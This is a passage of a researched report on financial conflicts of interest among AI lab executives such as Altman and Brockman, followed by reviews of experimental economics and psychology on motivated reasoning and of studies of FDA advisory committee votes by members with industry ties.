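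It is hard to say how much of the increase came from OpenAI. Helion had also reported progress with its test machine, and investors were looking for ways to profit from data centres' demand for power. Stenlund (2026) reports in *USA går in med miljarder i Sam Altmans kärnfusionsbolag* that the US government now plans to put $175 million into the company. Helion may still fail. It has promised Microsoft electricity from 2028, a timeline that Stiffler (2026) described as uncertain in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*.

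Altman's stake in Cerebras is small compared with OpenAI's deal with the company. OpenAI agreed in December 2025 to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from the chipmaker and also lent it $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Claw Times put the purchase at more than $20 billion over three years, citing Cerebras's stock market filing, whereas Reuters gave the earlier figure of $10 billion. 新智元 reported that Altman's stake grew more than sixfold in the first half of 2026, which would make it worth about $20 million. That is less than 1% of what he gained on Helion over the same months.

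OpenAI has far more to gain from Cerebras's success than Altman does. Cerebras issued it warrants to acquire up to 33.4 million shares, which would be worth about $6.2 billion at the $185 offer price in Cerebras's prospectus, before any cost of exercising the warrants. OpenAI can acquire all of the shares only if it buys enough computing, so the company has its own reason to keep expanding, whatever its executives own.

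#### What the recusals covered

When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out the earlier work of suggesting a partner and persuading colleagues to take it seriously, both of which Altman did for Helion in 2022. An employee who later reviewed the deal would have known what the chief executive thought of the company and that he owned a large part of it. According to the House committee's letter, some staff avoided an internal chat channel about the proposed investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court.

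Altman took part in the Reddit talks. He said that they grew out of mediation under the threat of legal action, that the board asked him to join because he knew the most about the matter, and that other people were in the room. He called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal". It may have kept OpenAI from overpaying, since the directors could compare the terms with those of other data deals. But it depended on the board knowing what he owned. The Journal reported that some of the directors who fired him in 2023 felt they didn't know enough about his investments to see how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The board that took over after his return set up an audit committee to review such conflicts but did not publish the details.

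### Brockman's stakes and his tie to Altman

Brockman testified that he owned shares in Cerebras at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company, and that he has a stake in Helion. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026), a Reuters story, does not give the size of either holding. The holdings would have to be very large to rival his nearly $30 billion stake in OpenAI.

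Brockman's financial tie to Altman is more unusual. In 2017 Altman gave him a stake, then worth $10 million, in his family office, the private firm that manages Altman's investments. *OpenAI’s president does “all the things,” except answer a question*, a summary of the testimony, puts the stake at 1%. That same year, the founders were discussing whether to turn OpenAI into a for-profit company and who would control it. Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, warned Musk in an email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" because of the gift. When the lawyer asked whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

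Brockman did not yet have his $30 billion in 2017, so a gift of $10 million would have been less trivial to him then. It gave him a reason to want Altman's other investments to do well, including any that OpenAI might later do business with. This weakens him as a check on Altman. When a chief executive has a conflict of interest over a supplier, a company would usually want the next most senior person to scrutinise the deal, but Brockman was that person and he shared in the gains. There is no public evidence that he went easier on any deal because of the gift.

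### The inquiries and the replies

On 8 May 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether investments by non-profits were inflating the value of companies in which their executives held stakes. He gave OpenAI until 22 May to provide a briefing on its audit committee and copies of all its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. On 12 May, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its planned stock market listing. The commission declined to comment. In late June, 新智元 reported that the House investigation was under way. Neither the committee nor the commission appears to have published any findings since.

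Musk lost his lawsuit because the jury found that he had sued too late, and it did not reach the merits, according to National Law Review. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman acted properly.

Altman rejected the accusations, and his lawyers called Molo's questions "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". According to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Altman testified that OpenAI's non-profit has a stake worth more than $200 billion, and that he couldn't have brought it so much any other way. This is a fair answer to the charge that he stripped the charity of its assets, but it doesn't address whether he steered particular deals towards his own companies, because the non-profit could have prospered either way. Helion's spokesperson said that Altman had recused himself from the potential deal with OpenAI and had left the board so that the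 companies could explore working together.

Musk had his own reasons for raising this, and OpenAI said he was trying to help xAI by attacking a rival. That is a reason to be more wary of his interpretation than of the figures, which came from financial disclosures in the case and which Altman partly confirmed under oath.

### Executives, directors and relatives at other labs

Musk has interests on several sides of xAI's deals. Tesla, which he runs, agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI, and it sells xAI large batteries for its data centres. Tesla and SpaceX, xAI's parent, are both listed, so investors can see the main transactions between them, whereas most of Altman's holdings are in private companies. As a competitor, Musk also has an interest in how the public sees OpenAI. When his lawyers wanted to raise the dangers of AI at the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed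 out that he was building a company "in the exact same space", Fortune (2026) reported.

In 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI companies, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board, so he had duties to both Scale and its customer Meta. Alphabet owns part of its rival Anthropic and also rents it computing power, so it gains as both an investor and a supplier when Anthropic grows.

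Directors often represent investors. Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board in 2023, after Spark led a funding round. Companies openly accept such directors because investors want a say in how their money is spent, but some of the people overseeing a lab's safety policy then also have a duty to earn a return. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board the same year because his venture firm was investing in other AI companies. Stepping down ends such a conflict more completely than recusal does, but the company loses an experienced director.

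Family ties can also connect a funder to the company it funds. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, granted OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI, and the siblings later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships when it published the grant. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Mathur lists Good Ventures among Helion's existing backers. A major funder of AI safety research therefore stands to gain, as Altman does, from growth in electricity demand.

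### Which judgments an outside stake could affect

A stake in power or chips pays off when AI companies build more data centres, almost regardless of which company builds them. Helion's first plant, for example, is supposed to supply Microsoft. Altman therefore has a different incentive from an OpenAI engineer who owns shares. If OpenAI delayed a model from March to June because of a worrying test, the engineer might lose money, but Helion would hardly be affected, since it doesn't expect to sell electricity before 2028. A lasting limit on how much computing labs may use would be much worse for Helion. If such a limit cut Helion's value by a fifth, Altman would lose more than $800 million on his $4.1 billion stake.

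Altman's largest outside holding, a stake in a fusion company, is thus more relevant to his views on the pace of AI development than to his views on whether a particular model is safe. He regularly speaks in public about questions of pace, such as whether governments should cap training runs and how urgently a country needs new power plants, and most listeners would not think of his fusion investment when he does.

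Retro Biosciences is different because it uses AI for biology. Labs restrict what their models will do in biology because biological knowledge could help someone make a weapon. Strict safeguards can also hinder legitimate drug research, so the owner of a biotech company has some reason to prefer looser ones. Such a stake could affect a judgment about one model's release, although OpenAI could also give a trusted partner special access and keep the restrictions for everyone else. Stripe gains from online commerce in general, so a stake in it has little bearing on judgments about pace or safety.

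Some of these incentives favour caution. An accident at any lab could lead governments to restrict all of them, and an investor in a company that supplies every lab would lose money whichever one was responsible. Someone who owns shares in only one lab might gain from a competitor's accident. The supplier's investor therefore has a stronger financial reason to care about safety across the industry, but only about harms that would reduce demand for power and chips.

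Recusal doesn't work well for judgments about pace. Altman can recuse himself from a board vote on a contract with Helion, but not from deciding how much computing OpenAI needs, because that is a central part of his job. He testified that securing energy and computing took up "a huge percentage" of his time. The rules for US federal employees would normally bar someone with a stake like his in Helion from working even on general policy that affected the company.

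Altman's investments may also follow from his beliefs. Someone who expects AI to need vast amounts of electricity has a good reason to invest in a power company and to say publicly that more power is needed. Altman backed Helion in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded and long before OpenAI had any use for a power plant, so the stake can't have begun as a bet on OpenAI's contracts. It has since become a much larger part of his wealth, so changing his mind could now cost him more money. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), he has also pledged startup shares as collateral for a credit line. A fall in their value could create trouble with the lender.

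The interests and deals are well documented, but there is no public evidence that they have changed Altman's or Brockman's judgment of AI risk. The trial could not have provided such evidence, because Gonzalez Rogers told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity. The House committee asked about valuations and charitable funds, which are also separate from risk.

An executive's motives are hard to infer from a decision. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year because it wanted to put safety and alignment first. A chief executive with billions in OpenAI shares would have given up an early chance to sell, so Altman's lack of direct equity may have made it easier for him to be cautious. But US rules require listed companies to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which their executives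 have a material interest. The delay also postpones that disclosure, though no public evidence shows that this influenced the decision.

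## Theory and laboratory experiments on judgment with money at stake

Accurate beliefs help people make good decisions, but beliefs also affect how people feel while they wait for the outcome. A shareholder in a lab who thinks its models are safe can look forward to being rich, while one who expects a disaster has to live with that prospect, perhaps for years. Economists have built models in which people accept less accurate beliefs in order to feel better, usually without knowing it. Experimenters have tested this by randomly assigning people a stake in one answer to a question and checking whether their beliefs shift towards that answer.

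### A model of comfortable beliefs

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) presents the best-known model. It assumes that people enjoy expecting good outcomes, that this optimism leads to worse decisions, and that beliefs settle where the enjoyment balances the harm from those decisions. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) reviews a wider family of such models. The version below is much simpler than any of these and keeps only the basic trade-off.

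Suppose the evidence supports a probability p that a lab's next model will cause serious harm, and an engineer at the lab comes to believe that the probability is q. Her stake, s, is what she gains if no harm occurs. The weight a measures how much she enjoys looking forward to that gain, and k measures how much a mistaken belief costs her personally. Her belief settles at the q that maximises

a·s·(1 − q) − (k/2)·(q − p)²

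The first part is the pleasure of anticipation, which grows as q falls. The second is the cost of error, which grows with the square of the distance between her belief and the evidence. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero, so −a·s − k(q − p) = 0, and therefore

q = p − a·s/k

If p is 20% and a·s/k is 5 percentage points, she believes that the risk is 15%. Doubling her stake would lower her belief to 10%. Doubling the cost of error instead would raise it to 17.5%. (The formula holds only while a·s/k is smaller than p, since a probability cannot be negative.)

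She ends up with some bias because small errors do very little harm. In this example, lowering her estimate by one point gains her ten times as much in pleasant anticipation as she loses from being less accurate. At ten points, the gain and loss are equal, and her net gain is largest at five. Brunnermeier and Parker call this a first-order gain with a second-order cost.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, people deceive themselves subconsciously. Bénabou and Tirole describe how people can do this in practice, by avoiding sources that might hold bad news or by finding reasons to discount the news once they receive it. The engineer might never get round to running a test that could give a worrying result, or might run it and decide that the result came from an unrealistic set-up.

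The formula assumes every extra dollar is equally pleasant to anticipate, which is doubtful for someone already rich. It also assumes optimism is always the comfortable belief. Bénabou and Tirole point out that pessimism sometimes serves people better, as when a successful student tells herself the next exam will be much harder so that she keeps studying. An engineer whose job is to find flaws in models may have a similar reason to expect many flaws.

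### Slow feedback and shared danger

The penalty for error, k, depends on how soon and how surely it follows the mistake. If an engineer wrongly thinks her code will run, she finds out that afternoon. If she thinks the risk of a catastrophe is 15% when the evidence supports 20%, she may learn nothing for years, because a long period without a catastrophe is quite likely under either figure. Brunnermeier and Parker argue that beliefs are more rational when people have more to lose from bias. Consistent with this, they note that weather forecasters and people who set published gambling odds predict very accurately.

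A mistaken belief also does its holder little harm when it hardly changes the outcome. The usual example is a voter, whose mistaken political opinions do her almost no harm because a single vote rarely decides an election. Suppose many people contribute to deciding whether to release a model that has a 20% chance of causing a deadly catastrophe, and the engineer's error makes release 0.1 percentage points more likely. Her error then adds one chance in 5,000 to her risk of dying. A chief executive who makes the decision alone has a much larger k.

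In the model, an AI developer can underestimate the risk of a catastrophe even if it would kill her too. The danger to her own life raises s, because she has more to look forward to if all goes well and more to fear if it does not. It also raises k, but only to the extent that her belief affects the outcome. If counting her own survival triples s but raises k by half, her bias grows from 5 percentage points to 10, and she believes the risk is 10% instead of 15%. Fear of death makes her more accurate only if it raises k by a larger proportion than s, which is most likely if she has the power to stop the project.

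Groups can make this worse through a mechanism Bénabou and Tirole call "Mutually Assured Delusion". If an engineer's colleagues ignore bad news and press on, the bad outcome becomes worse for her too and harder to face, so denial spreads. In Bénabou's earlier analysis, this spread was more likely when group members shared a fate they had few ways to escape, and when the bad outcome was rare but very severe. Many descriptions of an AI catastrophe fit those conditions. But the same mechanism can keep a group realistic, because colleagues who respond to warnings make the bad outcome easier to face.

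Bénabou and Tirole's main illustration is NASA before the two space shuttle disasters, when managers reinterpreted evidence of faults as acceptable. The managers did not own shares in the shuttle, so the case illustrates shared denial and has little to do with equity. Nobody has measured a or k for AI developers. The model explains how a bias could survive in intelligent people who would suffer from their own mistakes, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the bias.

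### Experiments that give people a side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file from a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They randomly made one person the plaintiff, who was seeking $100,000, and the other the defendant. The pairs bargained over a settlement, and delay cost them money. Each person also privately predicted what the judge had awarded and earned a reward for accuracy.

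When people knew their role before they read the case file, plaintiffs predicted awards about $18,600 higher than defendants did, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% of pairs failed to settle. The money at stake in the bargaining was the same in both conditions, so the difference must have come from how people read the evidence. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a later review, attributed the bias to people evaluating information selectively.

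Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, suggests that people may have looked for arguments for their own side to prepare for bargaining, and then based their predictions on the arguments they remembered best. The result therefore does not prove that they believed what they wished were true. An employee who spends her days making a product work could similarly come to remember mostly the arguments in its favor, even if she has no wish to be misled.

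Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran one of their experiments with 139 auditors from a large accounting firm. Each auditor read five accounting problems with no clear answer under the rules. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but the manipulation was only a few words about a hypothetical client. The auditors had also signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", which might have put them on their guard.

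For their second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people from the public and two universities and put them in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, each with an agent. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned a $3 bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

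These agents no longer had a reason to exaggerate, because their clients never saw the private estimates. The simplest explanation is that the agents believed their own estimates. They also greatly underestimated how much their role had influenced them. When asked, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Those effects would explain a gap of about $1 million, but the actual gap was nearly $8 million.

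The bias in agents' private estimates did not differ significantly with the form of pay. Some agents received a flat $9, some received more if their client did well in the negotiation, and some hoped their client would reward them with further business. In a third experiment, where every agent received a flat fee, the sellers' agents still gave estimates about $5 million above those of the buyers' agents.

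If loyalty to a client is enough to cause bias, taking away an AI developer's shares would still leave some bias, because she would still work for the lab. But the experiment is weak evidence that money has no effect of its own. It had 56 agents in six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, so it could reliably detect only a large difference between pay schemes.

#### Forensic experts

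Courts in the United States often hear from psychologists hired by one side to judge how likely an offender is to reoffend. AI developers do something similar when they assess a model, because they too must estimate a future danger from incomplete evidence. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

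*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a realistic experiment. Forensic experts attended a two-day training workshop, then returned weeks later, met a real attorney and scored four case files for what they believed was a state agency's review. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who thought the defense had, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

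Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reported that the prosecution's experts scored the three main cases about three points higher on average than the defense's experts did, on a psychopathy checklist that runs from 0 to 40. If one expert from each side were picked at random, the prosecution expert's score would be more than six points higher nearly a third of the time. The effect was weaker on a second instrument that leaves less to the expert's judgment, according to Palo Alto University. Some experts showed no bias.

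The experts' fee did not depend on their scores, so this experiment, like that of Moore and colleagues, mainly shows the effect of working for someone. Comparing the two instruments suggests that fixed criteria reduce the effect. An AI lab that decides in advance which test result would stop a release leaves its staff less room for bias than one that asks them for an overall impression.

Because the experts were randomly assigned, lawyers could not have picked ones who already leaned their way. Such selection also happens in real cases. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, the psychologist Tess Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

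Later experiments have given less consistent results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to assess a child's statement in a sexual abuse case. They randomly told each participant that the defence, the child's lawyers or the court had hired them. The three groups' credibility ratings did not differ significantly, but participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the statement than those working for the child's lawyers. Half of the participants also used a structured method from intelligence analysis, checking each piece of evidence against every competing explanation. This did not reduce the bias.

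This null result is weak evidence against an effect on ratings. The study planned for 206 participants but had only 159, so it could easily have missed a small difference. The participants also had less at stake than Murrie's experts, since they worked online for a voucher of a few euros and never met a client. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier groups of experiments that tried to create a bias with letters from the hiring party. The letters produced a bias in only one group, so the effect probably depends on how real the relationship with the hiring party feels.

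### Experiments that give people money

Mayraz showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. The students had no clients, opponents or arguments to prepare. Half were "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and half were "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for an accurate prediction. On average, the farmers predicted prices £452 higher than the bakers did, with a standard error of £123.

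That is just under 4% of the possible range, which is small but hard to explain except by wishful thinking. Students hedging against a bad result would have shaded their predictions the other way, so that the bonus made up for a loss. Mayraz excluded 13 students who admitted to misreporting, and including them lowers the gap to £390. The gap was larger for charts that students found harder to predict. Students who were more confident in their predictions were more biased.

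Mayraz also tested the role of k in the model by raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 in some sessions, which made errors five times as expensive. According to the formula, the bias should have fallen to a fifth, but it did not fall. He concluded that wishful thinking is a flaw in how people form beliefs, and that they do not adjust it to the cost of errors. If he is right, the model predicts too little bias in people with a lot to lose from error, such as the chief executive who makes the decision alone.

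Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, offer a way to reconcile Mayraz's result with the theory. In four experiments, 1,116 participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. They were less likely to identify these threatening patterns correctly, and the bias was stronger when the image was ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced the bias only in tasks where extra effort made people more accurate. Mayraz's students could not learn what would happen next by studying a price chart for longer, so extra effort in response to a larger bonus would not have made them more accurate.

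By this account, incentives for accuracy would help with questions an engineer can settle by running more tests, but would do little for questions nobody yet knows how to test, such as how a much more capable model would behave. The shock results are also the closest laboratory evidence on whether fear corrects denial, since participants who feared a shock became worse at recognizing when one was coming. But a brief shock is a very poor substitute for the prospect of death, and the participants could do nothing to prevent the shock.

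In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy and colleagues studied when the bias arises. Participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose and earned a commission for recommending one. Some learned about the commission before seeing the investments, and others only after privately judging them. The commission was the same for both groups, but advisers who knew about it first were more likely to recommend the investment that paid them. Those who had already formed an opinion found it harder to persuade themselves that the worse investment was better, and some were unwilling to recommend it knowingly.

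In a follow-up with more than 9,000 participants, Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia (2023) let advisers choose whether to judge the investments before or after seeing their commission. About 30% wanted to judge first, which protected them from bias, and more than 40% wanted to see the commission first. Employees at an AI lab do not have this choice, because they know about their shares long before they see a model's test results. An outside assessor could judge the results before learning who would profit from them.

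Bénabou and Tirole describe two more relevant experiments. In one, people made a prediction, randomly received a stake in the outcome and then predicted again. Those who would earn less if their first prediction came true often reversed it. In the other, people took a difficult test and then estimated how well they had done. Those who knew in advance that they could earn money by convincing someone else that they had scored high were 50% more overconfident, and they did convince people. A founder who has to assure investors that a product is powerful and safe is in a similar position.

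Some experiments find no wishful thinking. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu called it "elusive" in 1995 after several failed attempts to show that people overestimate the probability of events they want to happen. Kai Barron (2021) found no evidence that people learn more from good news than from bad when only money is involved, although earlier experiments had found this bias when the news was about people's own intelligence and looks. People may be more protective of their self-image than of their income, in which case an engineer's pride in a model she built could affect her judgment of its safety more than her shares do.

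### What happens when advisers disclose

People often disclose conflicts of interest so that listeners can allow for bias. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in 2005 with jars of coins. Clients saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned money for estimating its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent each client a suggested value. Advisers who were paid for their client's accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when the client did not know how they were paid, and about $24 when the client did.

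The clients discounted the advice after disclosure, but by less than the advisers had inflated it. The clients made worse estimates and earned less money, while the advisers earned more. The paper's abstract, reprinted by Decision Science News, suggests that disclosure made advisers feel "morally licensed" to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. The advisers may also have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* adds that bad advice is hard to ignore even when people know it is bad, because a number they have heard still anchors their own estimate.

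Later tests show that the harm from disclosure depends on the setting. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) found in a similar experiment that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) let advisers decide whether to accept a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Sah (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased when the setting reminded advisers of a duty to put clients first.

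If a lab discloses in a safety report that the report's authors own shares, most readers will therefore still not know how to interpret it, which is the problem Kassirer described. Disclosure is more useful to a regulator or rival expert who can check the evidence. It could help most if it led labs to have people without shares do the assessment.

### From pounds to millions

Random assignment makes it fairly certain that roles and money caused the biases in these experiments, and the private, paid estimates suggest that many people believed their biased answers. The size of the bias for someone with $40 million in shares is much harder to estimate, because Mayraz's students could gain at most £12 from the price of wheat. He also ran two sessions at half that stake. The bias was about half as large, as the formula predicts, but the sessions had too few students to rule out that it had stayed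 the same.

The bias cannot keep growing in proportion to the money at stake. An average Anthropic employee's awards are worth more than two million times the £12 at stake in the wheat experiment. If a bias of £452 grew in proportion, it would be far outside the range of possible prices. Experiments with stakes of a few pounds cannot show where the effect levels off.

Researchers can afford larger payments in poorer countries. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 students in Nairobi tasks that typically produce errors of reasoning, and offered some of them very high rewards for correct answers. Those offered the very high rewards took 40% longer to answer but did only slightly better or no better. This weakens the common assumption that people reason well when enough money is at stake. The experiment does not measure motivated reasoning, because nobody wanted to make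 these errors.

Participants in most of these experiments also had their role for only an hour or so, whereas employees hold shares for years. A bias could grow over that time, as employees collect reasons for their view among colleagues who share it, or shrink as critics and events prove them wrong. The best evidence on lasting stakes comes from a 2007 study in Argentina by Rafael Di Tella and colleagues. Some families who had occupied land near Buenos Aires received legal title to their plots while their neighbours did not, for reasons unrelated to the families. Years later, according to Bénabou and Tirole, the new owners believed more strongly than their neighbours that people can succeed on their own and that money matters for happiness. Owning a valuable asset had apparently changed their general outlook, but the researchers did not ask them to judge a danger that the asset might pose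 to others.

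## How drug advisers and guideline panelists with industry ties vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks outside experts to judge a new medicine in public before deciding whether to approve it. The experts vote by name, and some own shares in drug companies or take fees from them. Unlike the laboratory tasks, these votes concern real products that could harm many people, but the experts' financial ties were not randomly assigned.

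### What the committees do

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, including medical experts and one consumer representative. The FDA adds temporary members when a meeting needs particular expertise, and nearly every drug committee meeting includes a patient representative. A drug industry representative may take part but cannot vote. In April 2025 the FDA said it would remove industry representatives wherever the law allows.

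Advisory committees often vote on whether the FDA should approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found that the FDA usually followed its advisers between 2010 and 2021. When the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval.

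Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about their investments, consulting work, grants and other ties, and those of their spouses and dependent children. The FDA does not check these forms against other sources. The agency can waive a conflict of interest when the interest is too small to matter or when it needs the member's expertise. GAO describes a January 2025 waiver for a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA noted that the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside property. The agency publishes such waivers, but in 2019 it withdrew its 2008 guidance on how it judges financial conflicts and had not replaced it by March 2026.

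Votes on FDA advisory committees are useful data because each is a recorded yes or no from a named expert. Researchers can compare members with and without ties who saw the same evidence at the same meeting, so a difference between them cannot come from the quality of the drug. Before 2007 members voted aloud in turn, and an early vote could sway a later one. They now vote simultaneously, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) describe in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*. A member's public vote may still differ from what she privately believes.

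### Votes from 2001 to 2004

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees. Lurie worked at the time for Public Citizen, a consumer group. At 73% of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a tie to a company. Only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal.

For 76 meetings, the researchers could analyse a yes or no vote on a particular drug. They calculated a relative risk, which is how many times as often members with ties voted for the drug as members without them. For ties of any kind it was 1.10, so if 50 of every 100 members without ties voted yes, 55 of every 100 with ties would. Lurie and colleagues mistakenly described this as a 10% greater likelihood that the whole meeting would favour the drug. The 95% confidence interval was 1.03 to 1.17. This is the range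 of values that fit the data reasonably well, and an interval that contains 1 is compatible with no effect.

Their results for different kinds of ties were puzzling. Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 1.20 times as likely to vote for the drug (interval 1.12 to 1.28), although an approval would usually hurt the competitor. Members with ties to the maker itself, known as the sponsor, were 0.74 times as likely to vote for it, but that estimate comes from only 11 meetings, and its interval of 0.39 to 1.39 is consistent with a large effect in either direction.

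The FDA responded that members with ties tended to vote against the financial interest of the companies that paid them. It then commissioned a larger study from a consultancy, the Eastern Research Group. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added medical devices and biological products and extended the data to early 2008. It found no evidence that having a financial interest made members more likely to vote in its favour.

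Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any company might reflect a favourable attitude to the industry. If so, the members could have held their opinions before they received any money. A competitor can also gain from an approval, for instance if its own drug works in the same way and the vote makes that drug more likely to be approved later.

#### Whether the ties changed any result

Removing the members with ties would not have turned a favourable result into an unfavourable one, or the reverse, in any of the 76 meetings. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that supporters of the FDA took this as proof that its rules were working. The newspaper said that no result would have changed in 221 meetings, but only 76 of those had a vote that the researchers could test, and 34 of the 76 were unanimous.

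Removing members with ties would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. This imbalance may partly reflect bias, but much of it could arise without any. If a committee votes 10 to 3 for a drug, removing any few members will probably shrink the margin, because most members voted yes.

A small bias in a minority of members rarely decides a vote. Suppose a committee has 13 members, about the usual number in this study, and those without ties are equally likely to vote yes or no. If three members have ties that raise their chance of voting yes to 55%, the chance of a majority for the drug rises only from 50% to 53%, assuming that members vote independently. If all 13 had such ties, it would rise to 64%. At an AI lab where everyone who assesses a model owns shares, no assessor without a stake can dilute the bias.

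Ties may have mattered in at least one meeting, in 2005, when a committee considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers voted in the drugs' favour 93% of the time, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Newspapers drew attention to this meeting because the split was so striking, so it is weak evidence of how often such splits occur.

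Removing a panelist's vote from the count also does not remove any effect her arguments had on the other votes. Lurie later worked at the FDA and then joined the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), another consumer group. In testimony published by CSPI (2024), he called the relationship he had found "small" and urged the FDA to keep asking its committees to vote.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

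*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), by the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter, is the largest study of individual votes. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors.

Her results are odds ratios, where the odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. An even chance therefore has odds of 1. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage for a drug on which members without ties split evenly. The intervals are rough calculations from the published p-values.

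| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Approximate 95% interval | Yes votes if members without ties split 50–50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.77 to 1.75 | 54% |
| Sponsor's advisory board, with no such role for a competitor | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 83% |

*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016), a summary by The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study, reports that members who owned an interest in only the sponsor also had higher odds of voting for it, as did members whom only the sponsor paid to give talks. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors had lower odds of voting for the sponsor than members with no ties. Unlike Lurie, Pham-Kanter detected no bias among members with ties only to competitors.

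One explanation is that competing interests cancel out. A member with $20,000 in the sponsor and $20,000 in its main competitor may gain as much on one holding as she loses on the other, while a member who owns only the sponsor's shares has nothing to offset her gain or loss. Someone who works for several companies also depends less on any one of them and may identify less with its products. An effect of identification would fit the large estimate for advisory boards, whose members work with the company as well as taking its money. It would also fit the experiments in which working for a client biased people even though they were paid a flat fee.

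Exclusive ties may not affect votes differently from multiple ties. The result for exclusive ties is statistically significant and the result for multiple ties is not, but their intervals overlap heavily. If the two estimates are treated as independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if both kinds of tie had the same effect. The advisory board estimate is clearly above 1, but the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

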